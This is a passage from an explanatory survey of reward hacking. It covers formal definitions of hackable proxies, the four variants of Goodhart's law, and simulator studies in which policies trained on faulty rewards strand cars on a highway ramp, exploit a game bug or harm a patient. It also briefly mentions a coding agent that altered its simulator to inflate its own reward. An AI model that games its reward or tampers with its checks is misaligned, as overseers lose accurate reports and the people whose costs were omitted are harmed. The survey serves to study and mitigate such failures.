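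"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" measures the drop in true return from its peak to its value at full optimisation pressure, with each reward rescaled so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. A drop occurred in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The paper also reports that drops were less severe for myopic systems, which give later rewards little weight.

The 19.3 per cent includes every case in which the true return rose and then fell, however small the fall, and it depends on the mix of cases tested. A proxy close to the true reward is less likely to cause such a fall. A proxy more than 90 degrees away usually lowers the true return from the start, which does not count. The test problems were also small and artificial, with random rewards, so the figure is not an estimate of how often real systems fail.

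Rearranging the formula gives $(1-t)R_0 = R_t - tR_1$, so, apart from scale, each blended proxy leaves out a cost $R_1$ with weight $t$, which resembles the omitted costs in the earlier sections. But $R_1$ is random and may have little to do with what the proxy rewards, whereas pedestrians at a junction lose the same seconds that vehicles gain. When costs compete this directly, drops could be more common than in the experiment. The experiment does show that the pattern can arise in environments that weren't designed to produce it.

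### Which proxies are unsafe?

A designer would like to know before training whether a proxy is safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, propose a test that assumes nothing about the path training will take, because reinforcement learning is hard to predict and often ends at a policy that is not optimal. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

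$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. Any set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy includes at least one more of the two rooms it counts, so the set is worth at least as much to the owner even if it loses the kitchen. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen but is worth less to the owner.

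The safe case depends on the robot cleaning a room either fully or not at all. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning the attic with a probability of 10 per cent scores 0.1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen, with certainty, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Although the proxy omits only the kitchen, it now ranks the worse policy higher.

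Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens almost everywhere. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the exact form of their theorem, which is that if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it, meaning that they rank its policies identically. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every sufficiently slight variation of that policy. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same return. The theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, and Skalse and colleagues show that keeping only policies that score well on the proxy does not avoid the result.

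The geometry of occupancy measures suggests why. If two rewards point in different directions, some change to the occupancy measure raises one return and lowers the other. When every slight variation of a policy is available, a small change of this kind is possible, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

Even a tiny omission is therefore enough to make a pair of rewards hackable. Suppose pedestrian cost at the junction had a weight of only 0.01. Mild would have a vehicle gain of 10 and a net value of 9.99. A controller that picks Extreme in 67 per cent of cycles and Present in the rest would average a vehicle gain of 10.03 and a net value of 9.95. This mixture scores higher than Mild on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the pair is hackable, though the difference in net value is only 0.04. The two rewards would still rank the four pure timings in the same order.

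Skalse and colleagues prove that any reward function has a safe proxy on any finite set of policies, meaning a non-trivial, unhackable reward that isn't equivalent to the original. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that their proof needs: the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on a single line. Along a line, a linear return can rise in only one direction, so any two non-trivial rewards rank the policies either identically or in exactly the opposite order.

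Skalse and colleagues describe their definitions as conservative. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the requirement for an unhackable proxy too restrictive to be useful. They argue that designers choose a proxy with some familiar range of behaviour in mind, so they define hacking relative to a base policy that represents this behaviour. A reward $\tilde R$ counts as a proxy if its correlation with the true reward $R$ is positive,

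$$r = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \mathbb{E}[\tilde R]}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R - \mathbb{E}[R]}{\sigma}\right] > 0,$$

where the averages and the standard deviations $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The correlation condition excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

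Suppose traffic engineers have used Present in half of all signal cycles, Mild in 40 per cent and Strong in 10 per cent. Under this base policy, vehicle gain and net value have a correlation of 0.96, and net value averages 6.4. A controller optimised for vehicle gain chooses Extreme, whose net value of 1 is below that average, so this is reward hacking. The high correlation did not reflect Extreme because the engineers had never tried it. If they had used all four timings equally often, the correlation would have been only 0.01.

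Laidlaw and colleagues checked their definition in five simulated settings, including traffic control. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy pushed the true return below the base policy's. They also used the correlation to prove a result about staying close to the base policy, which matters when nobody knows what the proxy omits.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Skalse and colleagues' test to just two policies, the optimised one and a reference policy. This connects the two definitions, because the test then depends only on whether the proxy and the true reward rank those two policies differently, which is close to Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

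Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that neither definition measures how bad the outcome is. We can know that two rewards are hackable without knowing whether the trained policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. A single base policy provides only a threshold, so a policy just below it and one far below it both count as hacking. If the base policy is very good, falling slightly below it may do no harm.

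They propose two reference values instead. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what happens if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, which they formalise as one drawn from the simplest possible probability distribution, independently of the true reward. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $d$, between 0 and 1, if

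$$V \le d\,V^{\perp} + (1-d)\,V^{\emptyset}.$$

At the junction, the baseline is Present, with a net value of 4. Extreme is harmful because its net value is only 1. Suppose a street arranged without regard for anyone's wishes were worth −20, an invented figure. Moving from Present to Extreme would then lose 3 of the 24 units between the baseline and that street, so Extreme would be catastrophic only to degree 0.125.

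This definition requires a probability distribution over possible true rewards, which a designer may struggle to supply in practice. Marklund and colleagues also argue only informally that the orthogonal value is terrible. They use an example from the computer game Minecraft, where replacing a carefully built city with random blocks would destroy everything the player values.

Comparing a controller with the current timing is the most useful of these tests for a city deciding whether to install it, as long as the city also looks at the size of the difference. Because of the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, the city can't avoid that comparison by looking for a proxy that is safe under every possible policy.

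### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant, whose wider usage of Goodhart's law came up earlier, distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal can come apart. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) both summarise them:

- Regressional: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing the largest error. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
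- Extremal: optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy tracked the goal and reaches cases that behave very differently.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal move together for some reason other than the proxy causing the goal, so raising the proxy directly may do nothing for the goal.
- Adversarial: someone with aims of their own games the proxy.

An omitted cost can belong to any of these types, depending on how it relates to the proxy. The junction is mainly an extremal case, because the harm is greatest under a timing that nobody had tried. It becomes a causal case if the engineers notice in old records that pedestrians waited least when vehicles moved fastest, and conclude that faster traffic helps pedestrians. Both could have happened at night because the streets were empty. If the engineers then leave pedestrians out of the reward, the controller will speed up vehicles at midday by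 making pedestrians wait.

The regressional variant can be dangerous even when the error is very simple, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. It sounds like the mildest variant because a designer can allow for errors of a known size, which *Embedded Agency* suggests doing with Bayes' theorem. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, the measure is the goal plus a discrepancy, $M = G + \xi$. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, they find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But if it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge discrepancies are more common than equally huge successes, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure.

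An omitted cost fits this model because the proxy is the true reward plus $wC$, so the discrepancy is the weighted cost. The result suggests that a designer should worry most about an omission when a few available policies impose an enormous cost, even if the typical policy imposes very little.

The adversarial variant requires someone to game the measure. The company paid per vehicle might do this, for example by sending its own vans round the block, but pedestrians waiting at a kerb are not. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also use the term for a policy that manipulates its own proxy, as the coding agent did when it altered the simulator. They did not think the models in their experiments were powerful enough to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that were.

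Some omissions do not fit Goodhart's law. If pedestrian cost had a weight above 6, vehicle gain would have been a bad measure of net value from the first step away from Present, even before anyone optimised it hard.

### When a small error causes a large loss

Karwowski and colleagues argue that a smaller angle between the proxy and the true reward makes a fall in true return less likely. But a small angle does not guarantee safety. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct an example in which a slight error, rewarding a means (an instrumental goal) as if it were an end, leads to the worst possible result.

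The example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1 because reaching it takes effort, and the terminal goal has a large reward, $M$. Moving from the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability $\epsilon$, so the system usually has to wait a long time. Moving again leads to the terminal goal, after which the system returns to the common state. A policy's score is its average reward per step, without discounting.

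The best policy keeps moving and has an average reward of

$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}.$$

With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is about 0.97. If the designer gives the instrumental goal a proxy reward of +1 instead of −1, perhaps to encourage progress, staying there forever earns 1 per step on the proxy. Continuing round the loop earns only about 0.99, because the system spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore stops at the instrumental goal and never leaves. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

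We can also describe this as an omitted cost. The proxy is wrong by 2 units in a single state, but it correctly counts a prize of 100. The corresponding polytope is very flat in the direction of the terminal goal, because no policy can visit that state often. A slight tilt of the reward is therefore enough to change which corner is best, and the new corner is on the far side of the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues describe a similar jump in a two-state example, where the optimal policy moves from one corner to another once the angle between the rewards passes a critical value.

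To state the result in general, Marklund and colleagues define a state's value $V_*$ as the total future reward that an optimal policy would collect from it, measured relative to that policy's long-run average. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates reward and value to degree $\beta$, where $0 < \beta \le 1$, if, after shifting and rescaling, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*.$$

They prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, maximising the proxy gives an average reward of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

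Designers can introduce such errors when they learn a reward from people's choices. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream for the sake of their future health, but a common method of learning rewards treats the choice as evidence of immediate enjoyment. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this method learns the value function plus a constant if people choose between single steps according to the future they expect and the comparisons connect all the states. In the three-state example, optimising that learned reward again gives an average of −1 whenever $M$ exceeds a threshold, which is only slightly above 1 when $\epsilon$ is small.

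The theorems about severe loss apply only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice. They expect similar trouble where high-reward states are hard to revisit and states that merely lead towards them are easy to revisit. They cite, for example, a 2018 study by Ibarz and others that trained a system on the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. To finish the level, the system had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

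## What happened in simulated control tasks when a cost was left out?

In 2022, Pan and colleagues trained policies in simulators of a highway, a pandemic, a diabetic patient and a video game, using faulty rewards that a designer might plausibly write. These rewards had a recognisable purpose, unlike the random rewards that Karwowski and colleagues later used, for which a fall in true return did not represent harm to anyone. Researchers were still using three of the four simulators in 2026.

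### Nine proxies in four simulators

Most cars in the highway simulator follow a standard model of human driving, in which each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car in front. The learned policy sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among them.

The pandemic simulator models the spread of COVID-19 through a population, using data from Austin, Texas. Social distancing rules have five levels. Each day the policy receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and then raises, lowers or keeps the current level.

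In the glucose simulator, the policy reads a noisy sensor every five minutes and sets the insulin dose for a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the video game, Riverraid, the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

Pan and colleagues trained policies on each of their nine proxies and scored them on the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the policy network, changing its number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. They used size as a stand-in for optimisation pressure because a larger network can represent more policies.

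| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Highway | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Highway | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Highway | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
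| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of the patient's expense | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the policy's behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size, and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

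### The four harmless cases

In three of the four harmless cases, the proxy included every item in the true reward but gave one too little weight. The highway policies still lost some reward for accelerating hard, and the pandemic policies still lost some for damage to health. Larger networks did not exploit the error in weighting enough to lower the true reward.

Only one of the four proxies with a wrong weight did harm, and it penalised lane changes too little. Four of the five proxies that left out a quantity, replaced it or measured it in too small an area did harm. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that giving a cost too little weight may be much safer than leaving it out.

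The remaining harmless case is more surprising. Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks did better on both rewards, even though destroying enemies earns points and the plane was penalized for shooting. They steered better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which also earn points. Similarly, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a teacher's work on basic skills can help with higher-order ones.

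Some policies still exploited this proxy through a bug that holds the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running. The stationary plane survives without shooting, so the policy earns a high proxy reward.

Here too, "harmless" refers only to the effect of network size. In a separate Riverraid test, Pan and colleagues varied the training time instead, apparently using the same proxy, which gave smooth movement too little weight. The true reward rose with the proxy at first, then fell as training continued. Testing only larger networks would have missed this decline.

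### The highway ramp

In the simulated highway task, cars from a ramp have to merge into busy traffic. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the autonomous cars, which slightly slowed the cars on the highway. Larger networks stopped the autonomous cars on the ramp so that they never merged. This kept the road clear for the highway drivers but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck on the ramp.

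An example with invented numbers shows why this raises the proxy. Suppose there are 20 cars, and that when one of them merges, all 20 travel at 18 metres per second. If the merging car stops on the ramp instead, the other 19 can travel at 20 metres per second. The proxy, average speed, then rises from 18 to (19 × 20 + 0) / 20 = 19 metres per second.

The result depends on how many cars benefit. If there were only five cars, with four travelling at 20 and one stopped, their average speed would be 16, and the policy would do better to merge. But Pan and colleagues point out that the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp.

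Suppose each car has to travel 900 metres. If the car merges, every trip takes 50 seconds, for a total of 1,000 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 trips take 45 seconds each, or 855 seconds together. Stopping makes the total worse once the stopped car's trip takes more than 145 seconds. If its passengers are stuck for ten minutes, the total is at least 1,455 seconds.

The proxy counts the stopped car as a car with a speed of zero. Speed can't fall any lower, so the average stays at 19 whether the passengers wait for a minute or an hour. The proxy therefore leaves out the length of the wait, even though every extra minute adds to their commute time.

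The true reward in this example can also be higher when one car has to wait. If the car stopped and its trip took 110 seconds, the total would be 965 seconds, less than when everyone merged smoothly. One passenger would lose a minute so that 19 drivers could save five seconds each. Whether that is fair is a separate question from whether the proxy tracks total commute time.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the terms in its version of the proxy and true rewards. Both include acceleration, with a weight of 1, and headway, the distance between cars, with a weight of 0.1. They differ only in that the proxy uses speed and the true reward uses commute time, each with a weight of 1.

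### The pandemic

In the pandemic simulator, the proxy reward leaves out political cost. Pan and colleagues measured health by intensive care use and the economy by the level of restrictions, and lower was better for both.

The policy with the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the one with the smaller network. By acting before infections had spread widely, it kept both intensive care use and restrictions low on average. But this meant imposing strict rules when the public could see few signs of an outbreak. Pan and colleagues argue that this could be politically damaging and might lead to unrest. The government would lose support first, and the public would also suffer if unrest followed.

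Some people would call the larger network's policy better because it kept more people out of intensive care and imposed fewer restrictions on average, probably the two results most citizens would ask for. Someone who thinks political cost is a problem for politicians could argue that the proxy is the better goal and that the true reward penalizes a government for acting in time.

A reasonable objection is that restrictions work only if people follow them. If early restrictions cost a government public trust, people may ignore later ones, which would harm public health too. The simulator may not capture this, because the level of restrictions directly affects how the population behaves, and political cost seems to appear only as a term in the reward.

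The verdict therefore depends on the weight chosen for political cost. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, the proxy gives infections a weight of 10, low restrictions 0.1 and smooth changes in policy 0.01. The true reward adds political cost with a weight of 10, the same as infections. The terms may be on different scales, so the weights do not show exactly how much each one matters, but the designers evidently did not intend political cost as a minor correction.

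*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that, in later experiments, training on the proxy led to strict lockdowns even when infection rates were low, and that the policy kept them in place. This policy is harder to defend than that of Pan and colleagues' larger network, which at least kept restrictions low on average. The small weight on restrictions may explain the difference, since a long lockdown lowers the reward only slightly if it prevents even a few infections.

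### The glucose controller

In Pan and colleagues' version of the glucose task, the proxy is a medical measure of the patient's health risk, and the true reward is based on the expected cost to the patient of insulin and any hospital visits. Pan and colleagues argue that a patient with little money may prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest one.

Larger networks reduced the health risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues compared the costs using average US prices of \$1,350 for an emergency visit for low blood sugar and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. They found that the larger network's treatment cost the patient more overall.

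It is odd to call this a failure, because the true reward counts only the price of an emergency and gives no value to avoiding the fear, the injury or the risk of death. Many patients would pay an extra \$250 to avoid an emergency. The proxy also replaces the true reward's goal with a different one, rather than just omitting a cost. A true reward that weighted both health and expense would be a better test of an omitted cost.

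Later papers reverse the two rewards. In the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward measures the patient's health and the proxy measures the cost of treatment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* and Liu and colleagues do the same. The patient's health now suffers so that somebody, perhaps an insurer, can save money. Most readers will recognise this as harm much more easily.

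The later glucose results therefore do not replicate those of Pan and colleagues. A policy that spends more on insulin to keep the patient healthy counts as a failure in Pan and colleagues' experiment but as a success in the later work. Both sets of results support the broader point that optimising either health or cost can make the other worse, but they differ on which one the designer should want.

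### Why larger networks behaved differently

Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the range of policies that training can effectively search. In terms of occupancy measures, a small network can reach only part of the polytope, and the policy that scores highest on the proxy may lie outside that part. On the ramp, their example of acceptable driving was a network with a single layer of four hidden units, which had not learned to exploit the proxy by stopping.

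This may also help explain why the changes were sudden. A car that hesitates on the ramp and then merges slowly would probably force the cars behind it to brake harder, which lowers the average speed. Stopping raises the average only if the car stays off the highway. There may therefore be no gradual way to move from merging well to not merging at all, and a network that can find the second policy switches to it. Pan and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits the behaviour they describe.

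The researchers acknowledge that larger networks are not always more capable, so they also varied how precisely the policy could act and how much information it had. In the highway simulation, they rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly the same but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, they gave the policy better information by increasing the rate of random testing. Again the proxy reward barely changed, while the true reward fell slightly.

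In both of these tests, the extra capability worsened the outcome without noticeably improving the proxy score. This is consistent with Karwowski and colleagues' geometric account, in which a policy can change a lot late in training while gaining very little extra proxy reward.

These sudden changes make tests of small networks a less reliable guide to how larger ones will behave. An engineer might see a small network merge from the ramp without obstructing other cars and conclude that a larger one will merge even better. Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating from observed trends cannot catch every such failure, and propose automatic detectors for policies that behave unusually.

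The researchers' evidence for a general pattern is fairly limited. Three of the four sudden changes happened in the same highway simulator. The researchers tested the detectors on five traffic and pandemic tasks, each with between 10 and 23 policies that they could clearly label as acceptable or problematic. This evidence shows that abrupt changes occur, but it is not enough to predict the network size at which they will appear in another system.

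### How large the losses were

The clearest measurements of the damage are in the 2025 version of Laidlaw and colleagues' paper. For each task, they compare a base policy with one trained only on the proxy and one trained on the true reward. The highway base policy follows a common model of human driving, and the pandemic base policy imitates a mix of strategies that real governments used.

The table shows their true returns, with medians over five training runs for the trained policies. All the returns are negative, so closer to zero is better. The last column is calculated from their returns by dividing the loss from training on the proxy by the gain from training on the true reward, both measured from the base policy.

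| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 41 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 1.8 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 18 |

Returns cannot be compared between rows because the tasks use different scales. The glucose return of −599,000 measures medical risk, while the commuters' return of −57,380 mostly measures time on the road, so the roughly tenfold difference does not mean that the patient suffered ten times as much.

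The last column avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the units of the reward. The proxy lost about 41 times as much as the correct reward could have gained on the highway, and less than twice as much in the pandemic. But this ratio also depends on how good the base policy was. Human driving was already close to the best result the researchers achieved on the highway, so there was little left to gain and the ratio was high. The governments' strategies left much more room for improvement, at least as measured by this true reward.

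The third policy, trained on the true reward, beat the base policy in all three tasks. This suggests that the proxy caused the losses, rather than a fault in the learning algorithm or the difficulty of the tasks.

The losses were also large compared with the variation between training runs. The standard deviation for the proxy-trained policies was 3.53 thousand in the highway task and 1.6 thousand in the glucose task. In the pandemic task, it was 6.86 and the loss was 17.31, so the size of that loss is less certain than the other two.

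### What later papers found

The later papers mostly use these failures to test remedies. Laidlaw and colleagues found that keeping a policy close to the base policy could prevent the losses and often improve on the base policy. Liu and colleagues trained policies to do well under the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. These policies had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

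*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with the proxy reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, an evaluator compares runs of the policy trained on the current reward with runs of a reference policy and says which is better. The method uses these comparisons to adjust the reward, then trains a new policy. The policies trained on the corrected rewards beat the reference policy in all three control tasks.

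The experiments used a simulated evaluator, whose answers came from the true reward with some random noise. This assumes that an evaluator can recognise the omitted cost when it appears in a run, even if nobody thought to include it in the reward. That seems plausible for a car stuck on a ramp, but less so for a slow rise in a patient's health risk. The method also needed many comparisons, with 361 per round in the highway task and 6,241 in the pandemic task.

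When the researchers trained on the corrected rewards for longer, the true return stayed the same or improved in the highway and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse in the glucose task. A correction can therefore remove the failure that the evaluator saw and still leave an error that further optimisation exposes.

### How researchers chose the test cases

All of these results come from simulations, and the researchers deliberately chose proxies that might fail. Pan and colleagues did report the four proxies that did no harm, but the later papers kept using the failures. The later papers' highway and pandemic tasks come from cases in which the true reward fell, and their glucose task reverses another such case. None of the four harmless proxies is among their main test cases.

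It makes sense to test a remedy on tasks where the proxy is known to fail, since otherwise the remedy has nothing to fix. But this means that a failure in every task of a later paper tells us very little about how often proxies fail in general. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that the researchers shortened training to save computing time, and checked that optimising the proxy still reliably produced reward hacking under the new settings.

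The starting policy can also affect whether reward hacking appears. In one of that paper's tasks, a robot waters tomatoes in a small grid world, and the proxy also rewards the robot for standing at a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. Training started from the reference policy in the other tasks. In this one, the researchers started from a random policy, because they saw no reward hacking when they started from the reference policy, which already watered some tomatoes.

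Real systems also differ from the simulators in ways that could reduce or worsen the harm. The simulated human drivers follow a fixed rule, but passengers stuck on a real ramp would soon complain, and someone could switch the controller off. A patient whose cheaper treatment slowly damages their health, however, might not notice for years.

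## Why does the harm not show in the reported results?

Researchers could see the harm in the simulated tasks because they had written down a true reward and scored every policy on it. An engineer who builds a real controller usually has only the proxy and a few standard performance measures. If none of these depends on how long pedestrians wait, the controller can make them wait much longer without changing the reported results.

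### Training and testing on the same quantities

The usual measures in traffic signal research are narrow. In *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control*, Zhang, Nassir and Haghani (2026) reviewed 45 peer-reviewed studies in which learning controllers ran the lights at several junctions. The table groups the rewards they found.

| What the reward measures | Studies |
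|---|---|
| Vehicle queue length only | 13 |
| Vehicle queue length and waiting time | 5 |
| Change in vehicle queue length between steps | 2 |
| Vehicle waiting time only | 2 |
| Other measures, mostly of vehicles, such as delay, speed and throughput | 21 |
| Measures that include pedestrians | 2 |

Only the last two studies used a reward that counted travellers outside vehicles. Two of the 21 studies in the row above included emissions, which also affect people on the pavement. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) cites an earlier review of 160 papers on learned signal control, only one of which accounted for pedestrians.

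A vehicle-only reward would matter less if researchers tested the controller on other outcomes, but the tests can be just as narrow. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) removed the penalties for vehicle waiting time and queue length from the reward, separately and together, and trained a controller on each version. It compared the controllers on average vehicle delay and average queue length. This is a sensible way to find out which penalty reduces congestion, but the results would look the same whether pedestrians had waited 20 seconds or two minutes, because neither measure includes them.

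A missing reward term does not prove that pedestrians were worse off, and the studies don't provide the evidence to say whether they would gain or lose. Pedestrians often cross while the traffic alongside them has a green light, so a change that helps those drivers can help them too. Designers may also protect pedestrians with a fixed rule. The controller in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (Raeis and Leon-Garcia, 2021) has a vehicle-only reward, but it must keep each phase for at least ten seconds, partly to give pedestrians time to cross. This rule does not limit how long they wait at the kerb. As of 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no city that had deployed a learned signal controller, so few, if any, real pedestrians would have been affected.

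### How an average can improve while some people wait longer

Even a reward that counts everyone can hide some people's long waits if it adds all the waits together. Raeis and Leon-Garcia show that queue length, the most common reward in the table, equals the total waiting time of all vehicles when summed over time. A car that waits 100 seconds therefore adds as much to that total as 100 cars that wait one second each. They warn that minimising the total can leave some vehicles waiting intolerably long, because the reward does not depend on how long each one has already waited.

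Suppose 95 drivers on a main road wait 20 seconds each, and five on a side road wait 40 seconds each. The mean wait is 21 seconds. A new controller cuts the main-road wait to 10 seconds and raises the side-road wait to 120. The mean falls by about a quarter, to 15.5 seconds, although the side-road drivers now wait three times as long. Their wait could rise to 230 seconds before the mean returned to 21.

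Beyond that point, a mean over all 100 drivers would reveal the problem. But an engineer may calculate the mean only for vehicles that cross before the simulation ends. If the side road never gets a green light, the calculation leaves out its five drivers, and the reported mean is 10 seconds, half its old value, no matter how long they wait. Average speed had a similar flaw on the highway ramp, where a stopped car counted as zero however long it stood there.

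Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, report a less extreme case. They simulated traffic at 18 junctions in Colorado Springs, with robot vehicles that decide when to enter a junction without lights. They compared traffic lights with several learned policies, including one from earlier research that had no explicit term for fairness. The table shows the results for that earlier policy when 40 per cent of vehicles were robots.

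| Measure, in seconds | Traffic lights | Earlier learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 7.09 | 6.42 |
| 99th percentile of waits | 135.0 | 151.1 |
| Maximum starvation | 500.0 | 437.1 |

The mean wait fell by 9 per cent, but the 99th percentile, the wait that only one vehicle in a hundred exceeds, rose by 12 per cent. The learned policy did better than the lights on maximum starvation, which is the longest unbroken period in which vehicles on any one approach wait more than 60 seconds on average. The lights' figure was the highest possible, because the researchers measured for only 500 seconds.

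The case for the learned policy therefore depends on the measure. The pattern was also inconsistent, since the policy's 99th percentile was worse than the lights' at only two of the six proportions of robot vehicles tested. The 99th percentile can also miss harm to a small group. If side-road drivers make up less than one per cent of the traffic, they could all wait forever and barely change the junction's 99th percentile.

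### Why a high correlation is weak reassurance

An engineer who suspects a proxy might compare it with the true reward on a sample of runs, if the true reward can be measured. Pan and colleagues did this in their simulators. For a given size of network, they took one version of the policy from the first one per cent of training and another from the point where it scored highest on the proxy. They ran each version 30 times and calculated the correlation between the two rewards, which ranges from −1, when one always falls as the other rises, to +1, when they rise and fall together.

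The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases where reward hacking occurred. The correlation was lower for the trained policies than for the early ones, but still high. It was negative only in the ramp task where the proxy reward used speed instead of commute time.

In the earlier junction example, vehicle gain and net value were highly correlated only because the engineers had never tried Extreme. Pan and colleagues' result is more troubling because they also measured the correlation on the trained policies and usually found it positive.

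This can happen because the correlation compares different runs of the same policy. Everyone at a junction waits longer on busy days than on quiet ones. The table adds this variation to two of the timings, using invented numbers that keep the earlier averages.

| Timing | Measure | Busy day | Normal day | Quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Vehicle gain | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Mild | Net value | 6 | 9 | 12 |
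| Extreme | Vehicle gain | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Extreme | Net value | −2 | 1 | 4 |

Within each timing, the correlation between vehicle gain and net value is exactly 1, because quiet days improve both. But switching from Mild to Extreme raises vehicle gain and cuts net value. Across all six results, the correlation is −0.19. Training chooses between policies, so the engineer needs to know whether the policy with the higher proxy return also has the higher true return, which correlations within a single policy do not show.

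A sample of 30 runs is also fairly small. By a standard approximation, an observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value between about 0.3 and 0.8.

The check is still somewhat useful. Pan and colleagues found the worst reward hacking where the correlation was negative, and none in some cases where it was very high. A negative correlation is a good reason to stop training on a proxy, but the proxy can still be unsafe when the correlation is positive.

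### Can a detector find the harmful policies?

In many real settings, nobody can measure the true reward often enough to check it. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether detector programs could pick out harmful policies from their behaviour alone. They gave each detector a trusted policy, one that people had checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. Each detector then had to classify new policies as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers had already labelled these policies by their true reward.

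The detectors measure how differently the two policies behave. They run the new policy, stop at regular intervals and compare the probabilities with which each policy would choose each action in that situation. One of the measures is the Hellinger distance. When there is a fixed list of possible actions, the researchers' version of it is

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2,$$

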